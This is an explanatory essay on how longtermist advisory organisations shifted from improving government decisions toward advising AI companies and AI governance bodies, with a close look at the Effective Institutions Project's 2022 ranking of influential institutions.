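# From improving government decisions to improving decisions at AI companies and AI governance bodies

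## What it means to improve an institution's decisions

Improving an institution's decisions means improving its goals or how it pursues them. Since the mid-2010s, a small network of researchers, advisers and funders has worked on this in the hope of protecting the long-term future. They began mostly with national governments and international organisations. Much of their effort now goes to the companies that train the most capable AI models and the public bodies that oversee those companies. Some think tanks that once covered every kind of extreme risk now cover only AI and biosecurity.

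Most of these people come from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good. Many of them accept longtermism, the view that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so whatever shapes their prospects matters a great deal. Nobody can predict with much confidence how a policy adopted today will affect people a thousand years from now. Longtermists partly avoid this difficulty by concentrating on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, because such an event would determine the prospects of everyone who might have lived afterwards. They usually name nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI as possible causes.

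Powerful institutions matter to this argument because they can raise or lower these risks more than almost anyone else, and because their ordinary incentives do little for future people, who cannot vote or buy anything.

### How decisions became a cause

80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, publishes "problem profiles" that assess global problems for readers choosing what to work on. The researcher Jess Whittlestone wrote its profile on institutional decisions, which first appeared in September 2017. 80,000 Hours dates the current version to March 2023.

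80,000 Hours' *New problem profile* (2017), the post that announced the article, opened with the example of the American invasion of Iraq. The intelligence agencies had called it "highly probable" that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Policymakers took the phrase to mean near certainty, although it could as easily have meant a 70 or 80 percent chance, and they gave little thought to how likely the estimate was to be wrong. 80,000 Hours also mentioned a rival explanation, that the government had already decided to invade and this influenced what intelligence it collected. That would be an extreme case of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning towards a conclusion one already wants.

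The two explanations call for different remedies. If policymakers misread a vague phrase, requiring analysts to state probabilities as numbers might have helped. If policymakers had already made up their minds, better numbers would probably have changed little, and the problem was what they wanted or that no one could check them.

This became a cause, and not just a topic for business schools, because it applies to many problems. A malaria charity reduces malaria, but a government that weighs evidence better might better handle pandemics, wars, new technologies and problems that nobody has noticed yet. Whittlestone (2017), in *Improving institutional decision-making*, added that the stakes are rising. Today's institutions, on this argument, look much like those that failed in the two world wars, but the worst cases they must prevent are several orders of magnitude larger.

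By March 2023, 80,000 Hours was more guarded. In *Improving decision making in key institutions*, it still thought the work might be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but it reported that the people it had spoken to disagreed a lot about what to focus on. Partly for this reason, it doubted that such a loosely defined issue was as pressing as AI safety or nuclear risk. Its main worry was tractability, meaning how far a given effort can change an institution's decisions. New procedures immediately take up staff time and money and may upset people who benefit from the old ones, while the gains are abstract and distant.

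80,000 Hours considered another doubt. If better forecasts were so valuable, businesses should already be paying for them, and the slow growth of prediction markets (where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts) may be a sign that they are less useful than their supporters hope. This doubt applies less to other parts of the agenda, such as getting governments to consider people who will be born in 2150, because no market pays governments to do that.

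The 2023 profile also gives a reason to leave general work. 80,000 Hours advised that someone who thinks climate change is the most urgent problem will probably do more good by researching how to cut emissions than by studying why institutions neglect the long term. General work is most valuable for people who are unsure which problem matters most. With AI, however, improving decisions can also be a way to work on the problem directly. 80,000 Hours thought that corporate governance that helps rival developers of dangerous technology cooperate might be one of the best direct ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. So a person who came to rank AI far above other dangers had reason to keep working on improving decisions, but to change whose decisions they worked on.

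### Institutions, decisions and improvement

The original profile used the term "key institutions" without defining it. Moss, Clayton and Green, who set up a volunteer working group on the subject, initially defined key institutions as centrally managed bodies that can allocate disproportionate funds, or set rules, incentives and norms that affect many lives. Their group became the Effective Institutions Project (EIP), which published a framework with fuller definitions in the summer of 2021.

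EIP defines an institution as a formally organised group of people, usually with a legal identity. This includes ministries, companies and foundations, but not "the media" or "the public". Decision-making covers everything an institution controls in the process leading up to its actions, from settling its basic purpose to running a programme day to day.

"Improving" is the hardest of the three words to define. Judging decisions by their results rewards luck, because a minister can ignore every warning and still escape disaster. EIP therefore judged the process, using a checklist adapted from decision analysis, the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty. The checklist covers whether the institution acts in line with its stated goals, whether its most important decisions get the most attention, whether it considers enough promising options, and whether its judgements and predictions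 are accurate.

A good decision process can still serve a bad goal, so EIP described two pathways from better decisions to a better world. In the first, the institution's goals move closer to the interests of everyone its decisions affect, including people with no power over it. In the second, a well-intentioned institution becomes more likely to achieve its existing goals.

EIP's example of a change that belongs mostly to the first pathway is a ballot initiative in the Swiss city of Zürich. The Effective Altruism Foundation, a charity, launched it in 2016 to increase the city's budget for international development. Voters passed a modified version in November 2019 with 70 percent in favour. It roughly doubled the budget, to about $8 million a year, so that the city gave more weight to people outside its borders. The new law also directed officials to consider research on cost-effectiveness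 when they distribute the money, which is a second-pathway reform. EIP estimated the campaign's benefits at a median of 1,600 wellbeing-adjusted life years, a unit that combines length of life with satisfaction, for every $100,000 spent. For the same amount, it estimated 400 for giving cash directly to poor people and 4,000 for anti-malaria treatments. These very rough estimates suggest that changing the government's goals was a good use of money, but not obviously the best one.

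EIP's example of the second pathway is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and oversees food safety. The FDA already aimed to protect Americans from Covid-19, but it had to make highly consequential decisions quickly and with poor information. EIP suggested that an agency-wide emergency protocol, prepared in advance, would help it do better next time.

EIP also used the FDA to show how one might estimate the value of such a reform. It estimated that at most about 0.17 percentage points of this century's existential risk depend on the agency's actions. It guessed that a serious effort could remove 60 percent of that, and that other reformers would deliver about half of the improvement anyway. Multiplying these figures gives an upper limit of roughly 0.05 percentage points, and EIP thought the true value was probably at least fifty times smaller. Every input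 is a guess (published estimates of the existential risk from pandemics alone ran from 0.0002 to 3 percent). The useful part of the method is subtracting what others would have achieved, which is meant to isolate counterfactual impact, the part of an improvement that would not have happened without the effort.

Companies can also change along both pathways. An ordinary company answers to its shareholders, even when its profits come at other people's expense. OpenAI tried to build a wider goal into its structure by placing its commercial arm under the control of a nonprofit's board, so that profit would not take precedence over its stated mission of making general AI benefit all of humanity. In its 2023 profile, 80,000 Hours was unsure that this arrangement did enough, but preferred it to the usual commercial one. OpenAI has since reorganised.

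DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, illustrates the second pathway. In 2022, the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) ranked the world's institutions by how much good could come from improving them and placed DeepMind in its top ten. It described DeepMind as already professing concern for safety and working on safeguards. It was unclear whether that concern would influence decisions when money was at stake. Reports in 2021 had suggested that a Google review council would take over ethical oversight of DeepMind's research from the laboratory's own ethics board. EIP concluded that useful influence would mean ensuring that concern for ethics and safety continued to shape product decisions and did not become mere public relations.

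Each pathway has its own difficulty. Trying to improve an institution's goals raises the question of whose idea of a better world should prevail. Moss and his co-founders had talked about bringing institutions' values closer to those of effective altruism. The 2021 framework refers more broadly to everyone affected and lets its users choose between different measures of success. Even this broader wording is hard to apply to some institutions. The Effective Institutions Project conceded that no army will ever care about foreign citizens as much as its own country's, and that a group defending an oppressed people hardly becomes more altruistic by giving weight to the oppressors' interests.

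Work on competence carries the more serious danger because it takes the institution's goals as given. An institution that becomes better at achieving its goals may harm outsiders in the process, and EIP warned reformers to check for this before offering help. The warning applies especially to a company in a commercial race. More accurate forecasts and quicker internal decisions could help an AI developer notice a danger early, but they could equally help it reach a dangerous capability sooner.

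### The first audiences and their tools

The British Parliament was among the first places where people tried any of this. In October 2017, students at Cambridge set up the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations with support from the university's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Such groups bring together members of both Houses to discuss a topic, and have official recognition but no formal powers or funding. According to CSER (2018), the group aimed to challenge political short-termism, and its founding members included the astronomer Martin Rees, who sits in the House of Lords.

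The APPG for Future Generations worked along both pathways. It supported a bill to create a commissioner who would guard the interests of people not yet born, a post that Wales already had. Two of its staff also wrote a paper on how Britain could manage risks better after Covid-19, which is a question of competence. According to the group's report on the thirteen months to June 2021, the government later committed to reviewing its national risk assessment. The group spent about £63,500 in that period and employed the equivalent of 1.7 full-time staff, so the return looks impressive if the group deserves the credit. Its staff believed it deserved much of the credit, but admitted that attribution is very difficult in such a crowded field.

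Ministries had their own advisers, but the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, says it was founded because immediate political issues draw policymakers' attention away from long-term ones. It puts officials in touch with academics who study extreme risks. Its people have included some with government experience, such as co-founder Sophie Dannreuther, who had worked in seven government departments, according to a CSER biography. Founders Pledge's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists three areas of work, which are AI, biological risks and the government's capacity to manage risk. The third, general risk management, covers how a government finds, ranks and prepares for extreme risks of every kind.

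*Introducing the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance (SI)* (Stauffer and Seifert, 2021) announced an organisation in Geneva that would train international policymakers in the United Nations system to deal with uncertainty, complexity and unlikely disasters. The institute is named after Herbert Simon, the economist and political scientist who studied how people decide with limited time, knowledge and mental capacity. One of its first projects was a table-top exercise for people whose work involves the Biological Weapons Convention. In this kind of rehearsal, officials talk through an imagined pandemic.

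The two founders chose international bodies because global catastrophes need coordination between countries, and because existing longtermist groups worked mostly with the American and British governments. Nearly every state has a diplomatic mission in Geneva, so the founders also hoped officials would take what they learned there back to their own governments. They planned to make no policy recommendations of their own in the near future. Other organisations already supplied information about catastrophic risks, and the institute would help policymakers use it.

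Four tools recur in this work. Forecasting means putting explicit probabilities on future events and later checking them against what happened. Training teaches officials to reason better under uncertainty, for instance through calibration exercises, in which people learn to match their stated confidence to how often they are right. Advice ranges from private briefings to formal submissions such as *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, which Ord, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Mercer wrote to the British government on behalf of three organisations. A risk register lists the dangers a government faces, with an estimate of how likely each one is and how much harm it would do.

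### The newer audiences

The field has always included AI companies to some extent. The 2023 version of the 80,000 Hours profile suggested working in governments, large foundations and international organisations, and listed last the companies that create transformative technologies and the agencies that regulate them. These companies and agencies have since become the main audience for many advisers. A frontier AI developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Advisers may try to influence its board, which supervises the management, or its safety framework, the written policy on which risks the company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold.

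AI governance bodies are public bodies that assess, advise on or regulate advanced AI. They include AI safety institutes, which test advanced models and study their risks. Some of these institutes now have "security" or "standards" in their names; Britain's became the AI Security Institute in 2025. Governance bodies also include AI policy offices, such as the European Commission's AI Office, which prepare or apply rules.

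Advisers have come to this work by retargeting or by narrowing. Retargeting means moving the effort from one institution to another, as when a trainer who used to run exercises for diplomats begins to run them for an AI company's directors. Narrowing means advising the same audience on fewer subjects, as when a think tank keeps briefing the same ministry but stops covering volcanoes and nuclear war to concentrate on AI.

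## Which organisations changed, and what each one changed

An adviser who used to brief ministers on every kind of disaster and now talks mostly about AI may have retargeted, narrowed or changed method. Changing method means advising the same institution on the same subjects in a different way, such as by replacing training courses with written recommendations or by building software for officials to use.

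These changes affect a ministry differently, though they look alike from outside. If its adviser leaves to work with an AI company, the ministry loses that adviser's help. If the adviser narrows its focus, the ministry still gets help but hears less about some dangers, and may not notice. If the adviser only adopts a new method, the ministry need not lose anything.

Most of the organisations in the documented cases narrowed their focus, often changing their methods somewhat too. Far fewer are documented as having stopped working with governments in order to advise AI companies.

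### Fewer subjects for the same governments

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank that briefs British officials, named the same three areas of work from 2021 until May 2026. *We are hiring for a Head of Risk Management Policy*, a CLTR advert that closed in September 2021, listed them as safe AI development, pandemic preparedness and how governments manage extreme risks. CLTR gave the job to James Ginns, a former chief risk officer of the airline Cathay Pacific (*CLTR appoints James Ginns as Head of Risk Management Policy*). A month earlier, Jess Whittlestone, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile on institutional decisions, had joined CLTR to lead its work on AI. She came from a Cambridge research programme on AI, so she had changed subject well before CLTR did.

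Each of CLTR's areas had its own team, as the biosecurity adviser Sophie Rose told a committee of the UK Parliament. Risk management applies to danger from any source, not only AI or biological threats, so the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) described CLTR as working on two areas of risk and, more broadly, on risk management.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) counts nuclear weapon use and extreme climate impacts among the extreme risks on its *About* page, but places them outside its current focus. Its work could therefore help with such dangers mainly through its advice on risk management, which was also the part of its work closest to the original idea of improving an institution's decisions in general.

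CLTR's job adverts from 2026 show the change. In *Biosecurity Policy Manager*, which closed on 18 January, CLTR still named all three areas and said it advised governments and institutions "with a particular emphasis on advising the UK government". On 1 May, it named the three areas again in *Strategic Communications Lead* (2026), but the duties of that post concerned only AI safety and biosecurity, and applicants had to show commitment to reducing "extreme AI and biological risks".

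Five weeks later that phrase was part of the mission. When the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (2026) advertised for an operations manager on 7 June, its aim was to transform resilience to "extreme AI and biological risks" rather than "extreme risks", and it no longer listed the three areas. CLTR repeated the narrower mission in *Operations Associate*, which closed on 1 July, and in *Biosecurity Fellowship Manager*, posted on 22 July.

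CLTR appears not to have announced the change or published its reasons. A job advert's description of the employer is weak evidence on its own, because staff copy it from one advert to the next and may update it long after a decision or slightly before one. Here, though, the wording stayed the same across three adverts in a row, and the staffing is consistent with it. In early summer CLTR was recruiting a full-time operations associate for each of its AI and biosecurity units. Its Risk Management Unit still existed, but according to the June advert, the new operations manager would spend half a day a week on it. The unit may have been closing, about to become independent of CLTR, or small all along, and CLTR's public statements do not settle which.

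CLTR's audience barely changed. It works from Whitehall, where most British ministries have their headquarters, and Founders Pledge says CLTR focuses mainly on the British government. In May, CLTR said it wanted to influence policy debates in Britain "and, increasingly, in the US, EU and other key markets". That would add other governments to its audience, but no AI companies.

CLTR also took up a new method in 2026. It had always done some public work, such as articles for the *Financial Times* and evidence to parliamentary committees, but its main business was private advice to officials. The communications lead would build a hub to coordinate AI safety and biosecurity communications across Britain. The work included testing messages on the public, cultivating journalists and preparing experts for the media. This method probably suits the narrower mission better than the old one. A message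 about engineered viruses is easier to test on voters than one about how many years ahead a government's risk assessment should look. (CLTR had helped to extend that period from two years to five.)

The Simon Institute in Geneva narrowed its focus three years earlier and more openly. Its founders, Stauffer and Seifert, started in 2021 from the premise that policymaking in national governments and international organisations is the most influential way for people to coordinate deliberately around shared values. They saw four possible improvements: societies could tell a longer story about human progress that includes future generations, institutions could formally represent those generations, policy agendas could cover "tail risks" (events with a small chance of doing enormous harm), and decision-making itself could get better. They chose to work on decision-making because they expected improving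 it to help bring about the other three.

That reasoning is not specific to one danger, since a diplomat who has learned to think clearly about tail risks can apply the skill to a pandemic or a war as well as to AI. A year after its launch, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance still described its task as connecting science and policy "for longtermist engagement with the UN system". Its early publications were also fairly broad. According to Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance*, the institute delivered the first UN report on existential risk and rapid technological change. It wrote another report with the UN's disaster risk office on hazards that can escalate into much larger ones. Both reports discussed AI.

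In 2023 the institute narrowed its focus to AI governance, but it kept its audience of diplomats and international civil servants and the word "longterm" in its name. Its staff now brief the diplomatic missions in Geneva, teach courses in New York in English and French, and give live demonstrations of AI systems. One of their topics is compute governance, the idea of overseeing AI by controlling the specialised computing power developers need. They have also supported people working on the UN's Global Digital Compact (an agreement on digital cooperation), its scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

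The institute changed its method more than its audience. It has moved some way from teaching people how to make decisions towards advising them on what to decide. Stauffer and Seifert at first ruled out policy recommendations because they thought it risky to attract attention before they had built up enough staff and trust. During 2024 the institute responded to successive drafts of the Global Digital Compact, and in 2025 it recommended designs for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. It also explains technical developments in AI to diplomats, although the founders had meant to leave providing information to others.

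This makes the Simon Institute a mixed case. It covers a narrower range of subjects but still serves the same institutions, though the help it gives them is now quite different. A course on reasoning under uncertainty and a briefing on compute governance might both improve decisions about AI, but only the course is likely to help much with the next pandemic.

Stauffer and Seifert had classed the Legal Priorities Project as a supplier of information. The group studied how law could protect the long-term future from several kinds of risk. It later narrowed its focus to AI and became the Institute for Law & AI. Here too, the method stayed much the same, since its staff still do legal research for people who make and interpret rules.

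### New audiences and new methods

EIP comes closest to retargeting. Most of its resources now go to AI, and AI companies are among the institutions it tries to influence. It still tries to influence governments, so it has expanded its audience more than replaced it.

How much EIP changed is open to dispute, because EIP says that AI was a core focus from 2021. Its published work partly supports this. The main examples in its summer 2021 framework came from a Swiss city's aid budget and the American medicines regulator, which have nothing to do with AI. But EIP placed DeepMind in the top ten of its 2022 ranking of institutions, when ChatGPT was at most a month old, so it is unlikely that EIP was only following public excitement about chatbots. Most likely, AI companies were on EIP's list almost from the start and the share of its effort devoted to AI grew later.

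When 80,000 Hours changes its views, it affects which problems other people choose to work on, though it does not advise institutions directly. Its profile on improving decisions in key institutions dealt mainly with people and procedures, such as training forecasters or changing how officials report uncertainty. It has since published a profile on using AI tools to improve decision-making, for example to forecast events, check claims or help parties reach agreement.

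The tools need not have anything to do with dangers from AI, so this is not another case of narrowing, even though AI is in the title. A finance ministry could use an AI forecaster to predict bank failures, and an aid agency could use the same one to predict famines. Here AI is used to improve decisions, whereas the Simon Institute works on decisions about AI. The range of institutions that could benefit is at least as wide as before.

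The new method addresses the concern in the 2023 profile about the immediate burden of new procedures, since a good forecasting tool might take very little of an official's time. It does not reduce the danger of making an institution with harmful goals more competent. Trainers and consultants can choose their clients, but someone who releases a cheap tool to the public usually cannot control who uses it.

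The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit, was never part of the effort to improve institutions in general, but it is a useful comparison because it changed its method and audience while keeping its subject. It has worked on the dangers of advanced AI for two decades. In its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, MIRI called it very unlikely that research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. It therefore shifted its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. This moved it towards governments, whereas the turn to AI is usually associated with moving away from them.

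### Organisations that kept a wider range

Some organisations faced the same developments in AI but kept a broad focus. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank on emerging technologies, built up a large portfolio on advanced AI over two years, then moved all of it into a new foundation, Arq, led by Max Reddel. CFG said in *CFG's Advanced AI programme finds a new home* that Arq would be financially and operationally independent, and that CFG would continue to work on AI, biotechnology, neurotechnology (devices that record or alter brain activity) and climate interventions.

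CFG split because preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, had gone from a niche concern to a mainstream priority in the European institutions. It thought such a fast-moving field deserved its own organisation. The Simon Institute responded to the growing importance of AI by dropping other subjects, while CFG moved its AI specialists to a separate organisation and kept the rest of its work. A broad organisation can therefore respond to the rise of AI without dropping its other subjects, but splitting requires enough staff and money for two organisations, which a small institute may not have.

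CFG was doing substantial work outside AI before the split. *CFG Annual Report 2025* includes a market atlas and a governance map of neurotechnology, which cover, among other things, brain-sensing wearables that firms sell as wellness gadgets outside medical rules. CFG shows that a think tank can resist concentrating on AI. But all of its subjects are new technologies, and it does not mainly advise governments on how to rank risks such as floods and cyberattacks, so it does not fill the gap that CLTR left when it narrowed its focus.

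The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge is a better example, because it belongs to the same network as CLTR and has advised the same Parliament. In 2026 it submitted evidence to a House of Lords inquiry into how well Britain could respond, nationally and locally, to major risks and emergencies. Clare Hall's *Dr Nikolai Kazantsev contributes to House of Lords inquiry on national resilience* reports that Kazantsev's part of the evidence concerned the country's capacity to produce what it needs, a form of general preparedness that is useful in a war or a pandemic. The University of Cambridge's *Research Associate (Fixed Term)* records that CSER has also recruited a researcher to study environmental issues related to catastrophic risk.

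CSER may have found it easier to keep studying a broad range of subjects because it is a university research centre. An academic can spend years on volcanoes or supply chains without persuading a minister that the subject is urgent. A think tank has to show that officials used its advice, so it has more reason to concentrate on subjects where it already has contacts and a reputation. Neither organisation has offered this explanation.

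Other people in Britain are still trying to get Parliament to think further ahead. On 17 March 2026, politicians and civil society leaders met at the House of Commons to promote a parliamentary Committee for the Future, which senior backbenchers on the Liaison Committee had proposed. The School of International Futures (SOIF), a nonprofit that helps governments and other organisations plan for the long term, made the case for the committee in *Why long term national strategy is mission critical for British democracy* (2026). SOIF pointed to Finland, which brought such a committee into its parliament in 1993, and to South Korea, which set up a futures institute to develop strategies that both main parties could support.

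The proposal has much the same aim as the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, although a select committee would have formal powers. SOIF's main background is in foresight (exploring several possible futures before making plans), not effective altruism. Its campaign is therefore good evidence that general work on long-term decisions continues in Britain, but poor evidence that the longtermist network is still doing that work.

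### What caused the changes

People usually attribute these changes to progress in AI. MIRI did so most directly, reporting that developments such as the release of ChatGPT seemed to have shifted the "Overton window", the range of views that people can express without seeming extreme, and that many groups were discussing extinction from AI much more. CFG mentioned how fast the field was moving. The Simon Institute said it narrowed its focus because AI is "one of the most consequential technologies of our time".

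The Simon Institute's reason for narrowing to AI is incomplete. Someone can believe that AI is the most consequential technology and still think that training diplomats on pandemics is worthwhile. To justify narrowing, the institute must also believe that the next hour spent on AI does more good than the next hour spent on anything else. This might be true because few people in Geneva could explain AI to diplomats, or because the UN was about to create new institutions whose design was still open. Both are plausible for 2023, but the institute's short public explanation does not include this comparison.

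Forecasts of when AGI will arrive may be another reason. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the transition to AGI go well, and one of its main reasons was that AGI might plausibly arrive by 2030. If a reform of civil service training would take ten years to improve decisions, someone who expects the crucial decisions about AI within five will look for something faster, such as briefing the officials who will make those decisions or building a tool they can use immediately.

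The argument depends on the forecast. If AGI arrives in 2045, the slow reforms had time to work, and organisations that abandoned them in 2025 will have lost many years of progress. An adviser who is unsure might reasonably keep some of both approaches. 80,000 Hours has documented how forecasts influenced its strategy. For CLTR and the Simon Institute, one can only infer this influence because their staff mix with people who constantly discuss such forecasts.

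Demand from policymakers has somewhat better support. CFG relied on this demand when it described AGI preparedness as a mainstream priority in Brussels. Founders Pledge notes that the British prime minister agreed to host a global summit on AI safety in 2023. Officials preparing for it needed people who understood the subject, and CLTR already had an AI team.

Before the Simon Institute narrowed its focus, it also consulted the people it hoped to help. It held three workshops on preparing the UN for the future, attended by national delegates, international civil servants, academics, companies and civil society groups. According to the institute's *GDC submission*, the workshops identified a focus on AI governance in the Global Digital Compact as an important step. This is real evidence of interest, but it is limited because the institute ran the workshops itself and AI was a natural choice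 for a compact about digital technology. Wanting AI in a digital agreement also doesn't imply wanting anyone to stop working on pandemics.

There was also demand for the institute's original, broader plan. In 2021 its founders reported more than fifty interviews with policymakers and researchers, and said most of the policymakers saw a need for general support with decisions. If interviews justified the broad programme and workshops justified the narrow one, demand alone cannot explain the change. Advisers also help create the demand they respond to. CLTR's communications hub was meant to "measurably shift the salience of extreme risks", or make people think about them more. If it succeeds, ministers will ask for more advice about AI and biosecurity, partly because of CLTR's work.

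The House of Lords was collecting evidence on national resilience in the same spring that CLTR removed general risk management from its mission. A lack of demand in Parliament for general advice was therefore not the reason for the change, although interest in AI may well have grown faster than interest in resilience.

Funders could have influenced the choice of subjects through the categories they use. Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, has been one of the main funders of this kind of work. It recommended £4 million over three years for CLTR and offered to match other donations up to a further £3 million. It described CLTR as working on extreme risks, the older and broader wording, but placed the grant within its focus areas of advanced AI and biosecurity. Those are the two subjects in CLTR's mission today, and the part that CLTR has dropped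 had no matching category.

The Simon Institute's grant fits the same pattern. In *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance General Support*, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,461,194 over two years and described the institute as working on global catastrophic risks and on behalf of future generations, but it filed the grant under AI alone. The grant was nearly thirteen times the minimum of $113,000 that the founders had still needed in 2021 to keep going until the end of 2022.

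Both grants were for general support, so the recipients could decide how to spend them. CLTR could have used Open Philanthropy's money to pay its risk management staff, regardless of the label the grant was filed under. The funders may still have influenced the recipients less directly, because an organisation that hopes for a renewal has reason to show results in the areas its funder cares about. New projects may add to this effect, since they often need their own funding. CLTR's biosecurity fellowship, for example, builds on a plan that funders had already approved, and the operations associates in its AI and biosecurity units were to help write grant proposals. A unit that works on a subject funders have listed can apply for more grants and hire more people, until the organisation's mission describes what most of its staff already do.

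This mechanism could narrow an organisation's focus without any funder asking for it, but the evidence that it did so at CLTR is circumstantial. The grant's two categories match the two risks in CLTR's new mission, which is suggestive. But CLTR and Open Philanthropy could also have independently reached the same view of which risks are largest, which is likely enough given how much their intellectual backgrounds overlap. Founders Pledge, another supporter, recommended CLTR to donors for its work in all three areas, not just two, and counted the longer time horizon of the government's risk assessment among CLTR's achievements.

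## The 2022 ranking that put AI companies among the top institutions

Demand from officials and money from funders may explain why many advisers turned to AI, but neither shows that an hour spent on an AI company does more good than one spent on a ministry. In March 2022, the Effective Institutions Project (EIP) published an attempt to work this out, comparing institutions of every kind by how much good a large, well-designed effort to improve their decisions could do. It put two AI laboratories, DeepMind and OpenAI, in the same top group as the White House and the leadership of the Chinese Communist Party.

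EIP did its reasoning in a spreadsheet and did not write it out as a formal argument. As a set of premises, the case for working on AI companies would look roughly like this:

1. A few institutions hold most of the influence over the long-term future.
2. AI accounts for a large share of existential risk.
3. The companies that develop AI hold much of the influence over that risk.
4. Outsiders can change how those companies make decisions.
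5. The changes would not have happened anyway.

The conclusion depends on all five. If a company's managers ignored every outsider, advising them would achieve nothing, however dangerous their product was.

### From 1,207 candidates to 41 profiles

EIP began by merging existing lists of notable employers, private foundations, universities, large American companies and the companies that spend the most on research. It added government agencies and political parties, making sure to cover the most populous countries and the nuclear powers. It also asked its contacts to suggest powerful institutions in Latin America, Africa and Asia. This produced 1,207 candidates.

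To shorten the list, EIP took a catalogue of 55 global commissions that met between 2016 and 2021 and counted how many of their members worked at each institution. The most common employers were the United Nations, the World Bank, Oxfam International, the African Union, the Gates Foundation and the World Economic Forum. None of these six reached the final top ten, although one UN agency did.

EIP also asked 92 experts to name at least five of the world's most powerful or influential institutions. Thirty replied, including foundation heads, journalists and a former ambassador. The American presidency or executive branch, Congress, the Chinese party or government, and Meta each appeared in more than a third of the replies. About a third of the respondents had some connection to effective altruism or longtermism. According to Ian David Moss, who directed the project, these respondents mostly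 picked the same institutions as everyone else. The movement's interest in AI therefore probably did not determine which institutions got onto the list, though it could still have influenced the scores.

The short list included every institution that at least two experts had named or that had links to at least four commissions. EIP added a few more that seemed important, bringing the total to 77. Volunteers then wrote three-to-five-page profiles of 41 of them, covering how each institution worked, how it affected people in normal and extreme times, and how capable it was of change. For 24 of the profiles, the writer had no special knowledge and relied on desk research. The other 17 had a knowledgeable author or an outside reviewer. No profile reached EIP's highest grade, which required several outside reviewers.

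The profiles supplied the inputs for a model with more than 1,700 variables. EIP imagined spending $100 million on a strategy designed for each institution and estimated the benefit in two ways. For existential risk over the next hundred years, it reused the calculation it had already tried on the US Food and Drug Administration.

The method for assessing human wellbeing over the next ten years came from EIP's 2021 framework. The user estimates how many wellbeing-adjusted life years depend on the institution in a typical year and in an extreme one, such as a year of nuclear war for the American military. The user also estimates how many of the ten years will be extreme, then scores the institution's likely performance from 0 to 100, first assuming no effort to improve it and then assuming there is one.

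The whole study took 250 to 300 hours and, by Moss's account, was funded by a grant of roughly $25,000. That is at most about seven hours for each profile, even if none of the time went to the survey or the model. EIP at first kept the spreadsheet private because Moss worried that people would share it without the caveats. Moss released it after a reader objected that he couldn't change his views based on calculations he couldn't see.

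### What the model produced

Seven institutions reached the top ten for both near-term wellbeing and existential risk. Four were technology companies: Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and DeepMind. The other three were the Chinese Communist Party's Politburo, the US Executive Office of the President and the US National Security Council. Google, the World Health Organization and China's State Council (its cabinet) ranked higher on near-term wellbeing than on existential risk. Alphabet, which owns Google and DeepMind, ranked higher on existential risk, as did the European Union and the US Congress.

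EIP put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 8 percent. It estimated that good work on all 41 institutions could reduce this by up to 1.2 percentage points, or 15 percent of the risk. The top ten institutions accounted for more than 70 percent of that possible reduction, or at least 0.84 points. They also accounted for about 70 percent of the opportunity to improve wellbeing, where EIP thought success could be worth as much as saving 30 million lives within a decade.

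These figures are extremely optimistic about cost. One reader pointed out that the summary could mean that a billion dollars would remove either about one percentage point of existential risk or a hundredth of a point. Moss confirmed the larger figure, provided the estimates for each institution were of the right order of magnitude, and added that the team had cared much more about the ranking than about the absolute numbers. The reader still thought that figure "quite optimistic".

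EIP described its results as something like an upper bound. The results left out the risk that a campaign might do accidental harm, and EIP recommended learning more about the listed institutions before starting work on them. EIP has since put most of its own resources into AI, but the 2022 study alone would not have justified that.

### How concentrated the opportunities are

If all 41 institutions had offered equal opportunities, any ten of them would have held about 24 percent of the total, so 70 percent is a lot. But EIP had asked its experts to name powerful institutions, and it chose the 41 from a list based largely on their answers. As a reader called Sam objected, the model can't be used to find out whether less powerful institutions offer better opportunities, because it hardly includes any.

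Sam suggested that spending $100 million to persuade university careers services around the world to give better advice might do more good than spending it on trying to improve the American president's office. He also mentioned campaigners against cages for hens, who won over companies before they approached policymakers. An institution near the bottom of a ranking can be the best place to start if those at the top later follow its example.

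Moss accepted much of this. He said his confidence in the claim about concentration was "moderately low", but that he would be surprised if the top ten's share fell below about 55 percent once the model covered the whole short list. That seems reasonable, because EIP had already profiled every institution in its highest priority tier and 77 percent of those in the next, so most of the missing ones were institutions it had judged less important. But the objection about careers services still stands, because they were never on the short list.

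The most influential institutions also change over time, though power may well stay concentrated. Another reader asked why FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange with close ties to effective altruism, was missing, and Moss called that an oversight. FTX went bankrupt that November. EIP mentioned Anthropic only as the company that several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers had left to found, but Anthropic is now a frontier AI developer itself. EIP noted that six of its top institutions were less than thirty years old and warned that any of them could be gone or much less important by the end of the century it was trying to assess.

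### How much of the risk comes from AI

EIP took its risk figures from Convergence Analysis' *Database of existential risk estimates*, for which Michael Aird collected every numerical estimate he could find. EIP acknowledged that the estimates for AI were generally much higher than those for other dangers, and that organisations involved in AI dominated the long-term ranking as a result. The World Health Organization would be crucial in a pandemic, but it missed the long-term top ten because the database's estimates of existential risk from pandemics were quite low.

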